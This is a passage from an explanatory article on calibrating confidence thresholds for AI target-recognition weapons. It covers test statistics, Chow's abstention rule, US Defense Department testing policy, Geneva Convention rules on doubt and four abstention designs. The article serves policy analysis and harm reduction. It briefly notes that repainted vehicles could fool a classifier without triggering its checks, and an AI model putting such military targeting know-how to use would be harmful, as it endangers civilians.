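To calculate the last item, the tester draws flights at random from the list, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original test. Each time a flight is drawn, the tester adds all its images to the new sample. The tester builds 10,000 samples this way, and the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of their results. The method fails when the test contains no mistakes, because every sample then has an error rate of zero. The tester must then use the calculation that led to 299.

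ECE still belongs in the report. It requires only each prediction's confidence and whether the prediction was correct, and its unit is easy to understand. It works well for comparing two corrections on the same large set of images, or for detecting a loss of calibration as large as the one under heavy cloud in the satellite tests, which is too large for any reasonable choice of bins to explain.

Calibration below the threshold also matters when software combines outputs from several sensors, because moderate confidences can combine into one above the threshold. Testers should therefore check calibration over the full range of each sensor's confidence, as well as the error rate of the combined answers above the threshold.

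### What official test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI. It focuses on supervised learning, which includes most target classifiers, and excludes generative AI. It requires test strategies to include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" and to explain how testers will derive other measures for the mission. It does not mention calibration, ECE or proper scoring rules, and it uses "confidence" only once, to mean the trust between a user and a system.

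Testers could still obtain the most important figure, the share of engagements that would be wrong, from the measures it names. One of these is precision, the share of positive answers that are right. If testers count as positive only the "military" answers above the weapon's threshold, the share of wrong engagements is one minus the precision.

However, prior shift changes precision too. Suppose 80% of military vehicles and 4% of civilian ones score above the threshold for "military". Precision is 95% if half the vehicles are military and 69% if one in ten is. If a test report gives precision without the mix of vehicles, readers can infer little about precision on a different road.

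The Department of Defense manual sets stricter requirements for test data than for model confidence. It calls for an independent test set that testers withhold from the developers, that represents operational conditions and that includes examples unlike the training data. It suggests measuring how much the test set differs from the training set and how closely it resembles field conditions. Test organisations must also support timely detection of changes in the incoming data after deployment, and their plans must state whether a model trains during the test. Following these rules would expose many of the shifts that make confidence wrong, if testers recorded the model's confidence along with each answer.

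The manual lists combinatorial testing as one method for covering combinations of conditions systematically. With five weather types, four terrains and three sensor settings, 20 well-chosen cells can include every pair of conditions at least once. Testing 299 answers per cell would then take 5,980 answers, instead of 17,940 for all 60 cells. This can reveal that fog and forest together cause trouble, but it can miss a failure that requires fog, forest and one particular sensor setting.

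Under the manual, testers may also use simulation to complement live trials, after they have checked it against reality. Simulation could fill many cells cheaply, but Camus and colleagues' radar classifiers were right more often on synthetic test images than on measured ones, so an error-free simulated trial is weaker evidence than an error-free live one.

As of March 2026, the Department of Defense planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains separate guidance for tests during development.

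The 2024 manual also makes the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Its head announced that existing programmes would continue, but the office has removed details of its priorities and structure from its website, making it harder for outsiders to find out who is responsible for test guidance.

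Test results are also harder to find. The operational test office has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Two members of Congress objected that the reports are an important source of information on the safety and effectiveness of major weapons.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 GAO study in which officials said that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The study included target recognition projects.

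## Setting an abstention rule for a weapon

Even with complete test results, a designer setting the abstention threshold still has to judge how bad a wrong engagement is compared with a missed one. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters, expresses this comparison as a number.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right engagement costs 0, a wrong one costs E and abstaining costs A. If p is the probability that the network's answer is right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × E. The weapon should act only if this is less than A, which gives

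p > 1 − A/E

If an error is 100 times as bad as abstaining, the threshold is 0.99. Conversely, a threshold of 0.9 implies that a wrong strike is ten times as bad as abstaining, so a developer who picks 0.9 because it is a round number has made that judgement without stating it.

In the formula, p is the true probability. Suppose answers with confidence 0.99 are right only 80% of the time in fog. With A = 1 and E = 100, engaging on such an answer has an expected loss of 20, compared with 1 for abstaining.

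Raising the threshold could help if fog inflated every logit by the same factor and left the ranking intact. With two classes, a confidence of 0.99 means the higher logit leads the other by 4.6, while an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a lead of 1.4, so the leads are 3.3 times too large. The designer would have to know this factor for that density of fog and raise the threshold to 0.9999998 for answers at the threshold to be right 99% of the time.

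If wrong answers are about as confident as right ones, even an extreme threshold achieves little. Here is an invented example with 1,000 foggy vehicles:

| Threshold | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 240 | 60 | 20% | 6,700 |
| 0.999 | 120 | 28 | 19% | 3,652 |
| 0.9999 | 40 | 9 | 18% | 1,851 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | none | 1,000 |

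The total falls only because the weapon acts less often. Each remaining engagement is almost as dangerous as before, and never acting gives the lowest total.

### Who sets the costs

The US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives no confidence threshold or maximum error rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its glossary adds that this doesn't mean never engaging. Before development starts, three senior officials must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets in line with the commander's intent. The officials could ask how heavily the threshold weights a wrong engagement relative to an abstention, but the directive doesn't require anyone to state this.

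A single ratio is also unlikely to suit every mission. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. He suggests using it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses park.

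These two restrictions affect different parts of Chow's rule. Suppose an area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 100 school buses. The drone would attack about ten of each, so half its attacks would be mistakes. If the exclusion zones cover 98 of the buses, that share falls to about 2%, which is still above the 1% limit for an error 100 times as bad as abstaining. But if striking an empty bus is only 20 times as bad, the limit rises to 5% and the drone meets it. Night also changes the conditions, so if testers measured the one-in-ten figure by day, it may not hold after dark.

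### When holding fire costs lives

Chow's rule in its simple form charges the same for every abstention. In missile defence, holding fire is costly only if the approaching object really is a missile. If p is the probability that it is, and M is the cost of letting a missile through, the system should fire when (1 − p) × E is less than p × M, or

p > E / (E + M)

Suppose the object is either a missile that would kill all 200 people on a ship or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. If every death counts equally, the threshold is 2/202, or about 0.01. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold is 0.5.

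With a firing threshold of 0.01, softening the probabilities makes the system fire more often, so it is no longer the cautious choice. A temperature of 2 raises a missile probability of 0.005 to 0.066, and the system would fire at an object it should have left alone. With a threshold of 0.9, the same temperature would make the system hold fire more often, and some missiles would get through.

Referring uncertain cases to a human is also difficult. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gives human reaction time as about half a second, even with perfect attention. A missile flying at one kilometre per second covers 500 metres in that time. This is why defensive systems have the authority to launch without human approval.

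The directive doesn't require the senior officials to approve one of these systems if an operator supervises it, its targets are objects and it defends bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption also covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where holding fire might result in the loss of only equipment. The testing requirements apply to all of these systems, including the exempt ones.

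### What the directive requires

The directive took effect in January 2023 and may have changed since. The White House ordered a review with a 90-day deadline, and in July 2026 Just Security described the update as still pending.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon must stop or consult its operator if it can't complete an engagement within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match its commander's intentions. Low confidence does not itself trigger this requirement. If a commander set a minimum visibility as a constraint, fog would be a reason to stop, whatever the network's confidence.

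Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Changes to the system after the first operational tests also need appropriate testing. The operating environment must be monitored for changes that call for more tests. A move from desert to snow could require new tests even if the software stayed the same. If the algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, the weapon needs a new senior review.

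The directive doesn't specify whether a network that adjusts its own weights in the field has undergone a change that requires testing. It requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. But each reprogramming is a change that needs testing, and showing a low error rate takes hundreds of trials, which delays the use of the reprogrammed algorithms.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition and that US diplomats called it deliberately flexible in 2016, so it is unclear whether a threshold fixed at the factory leaves enough room for judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants limits on these waivers and points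 out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Whether a probability can stand for legal doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main treaty rules on doubt. Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57, as quoted in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Lieber Institute article explains that the underlying rules on distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law.

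None of these articles gives a number. The law requires a reasonable, good-faith judgement based on the information that the attacker has or should have. The words "should have" matter for a weapon with a confidence threshold. A commander whose test report shows 80% accuracy in fog could hardly claim that it was reasonable to rely on a reported confidence of 0.99 there. If nobody tested the weapon in fog, the commander doesn't know how often it is right when it reports 0.99 in those conditions.

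A correct label also doesn't establish a target's legal status. A tank is a military object by nature, but Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. A network could correctly identify a pickup truck with high confidence and still provide no evidence of how its driver is using it. Attackers must spare soldiers who are surrendering or incapacitated, and the legal test is whether the attacker should have recognised their condition. A classifier that outputs only vehicle types can't report either condition.

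Chow's rule and the law also treat military advantage differently. With E = 100 and M = 900, the missile-defence formula gives a threshold of 0.1, so it would permit attacking a vehicle that is probably civilian if the potential target were valuable enough. The presumption of civilian status does not appear to allow this. Proportionality does weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but only for incidental harm from attacks on military targets.

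Low confidence is a good reason for doubt, but high confidence isn't enough to remove it. The duty to verify may require more than a confidence threshold. If the weapon has a working radio link and time to wait, doing "everything feasible" to verify the target arguably includes asking the operator.

### Four designs compared

A confidence threshold works only if the confidence estimates remain reliable. A designer can add a check that conditions lie within the range of visibility, distance, terrain and sensor settings that the tests covered. The weapon can either act unless the check detects a problem, or abstain unless readings confirm that conditions are within that range. If a visibility sensor fails, the first design continues to act and the second abstains.

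Suppose the weapon encounters 800 vehicles in clear air and 200 in fog. In clear air, 500 answers pass the threshold and 2 of them are wrong. In fog, 60 pass and 12 are wrong. The check fails to flag one in ten of the vehicles in fog. The default-abstention design never acts in fog, but it has no reading for one in ten of the vehicles in clear air, so it abstains on those too. The penalty is again 100 for an error and 1 for an abstention.

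| Design | Expected wrong engagements | Abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 14 | 440 | 1,840 |
| Threshold and check for fog | 3.2 | 494 | 814 |
| Abstention by default | 1.8 | 550 | 730 |
| Never act | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The threshold alone does worse than never firing, even though four fifths of the vehicles were in clear air. Abstention by default does best here, and would still do better than the fog check if a third of the clear-air vehicles had no readings.

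Both checks respond only to conditions the weapon measures. If the 200 difficult vehicles were new variants of a known truck in clear air, or trucks repainted to mislead the network, every reading would be normal and neither check would stop the weapon.

The fourth design refers doubtful cases to a human, and Chow's rule applies to the human as well. Suppose an operator receives 100 referred vehicles, engages 40 and is wrong about one. With a penalty of 100 for an error and 1 for an abstention, the total penalty is 160. Abstaining on all 100 would have given a penalty of 100. At this ratio of penalties, referral is better than abstaining on every case only if fewer than 1% of the operator's engagements are wrong.

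Operators under pressure may not be very accurate. Technology and Society describes how two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board, after misidentifying them as Iraqi. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the incident. An operator who sees the same foggy image as the network may do little better, so referring a decision to the operator is more promising when the operator has other information, such as reports from troops nearby.

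Fog also affects many weapons at once. If 50 drones each refer two vehicles a minute to one operator, the operator has 0.6 seconds for each vehicle. Referral also requires a radio link. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control, according to Just Security. A weapon built for such places needs a default for when it gets no answer. The directive refers to obtaining input "before continuing", so the default should be to stop.

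### Whether machines should be trusted to abstain

Wood argues that the principle of distinction regulates uses of weapons more than the weapons themselves, and that critics misread it. Using a recogniser that confuses trucks and tanks might be unlawful in a city but lawful against a column of tanks in empty desert. On this view, the law limits where and when commanders may use autonomous weapons but can't support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. Wood also considers the precision of these weapons a step towards less brutal warfare.

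Chow's rule gives some support to the hope that machines could be more discriminate than people. The rule sets a higher confidence threshold for firing when less is lost by abstaining, and an uncrewed weapon that holds fire risks only itself, whereas a pilot may risk their life. This advantage depends on designers choosing that higher threshold and on the weapon's confidence estimates being accurate.

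Critics doubt that anyone can establish the second condition. Wood summarises two of their objections: that machines miss the cues that separate lawful from unlawful targets, and that some are too unpredictable for any use to be discriminate. The second objection gets some support from the engineering argument in Technology and Society that engineers don't know how to test vision systems for all possible errors or predict when a misidentification will occur. That assessment is from 2019, and networks have improved a great deal since, but the confident errors on new subtypes and altered images come from much more recent experiments.

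The same article nevertheless rejects a ban. It proposes requiring weapons makers to prove that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than humans do in similar circumstances, and removing the makers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. If a weapon passed that test, the author thinks there would be an obligation to use it.

Human Rights Watch wants national law and a new treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. According to Just Security, more than a decade of international talks had produced no such treaty by July 2026, partly because governments disagreed on how to define the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed limits on how long, over what area and on what scale such weapons may operate, according to the Lieber Institute article. These limits would make it easier to keep a weapon within the conditions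 it was tested in, and they fit Wood's emphasis on how commanders use it, but they would not resolve the dispute over failures that no test has found.

Beating human accuracy is also too weak a standard for a weapon that can abstain. If pilots in fog are wrong in 25% of their engagements and a machine in 15%, the machine is better, but neither should fire when a wrong engagement is judged 100 times as bad as failing to engage a valid target.
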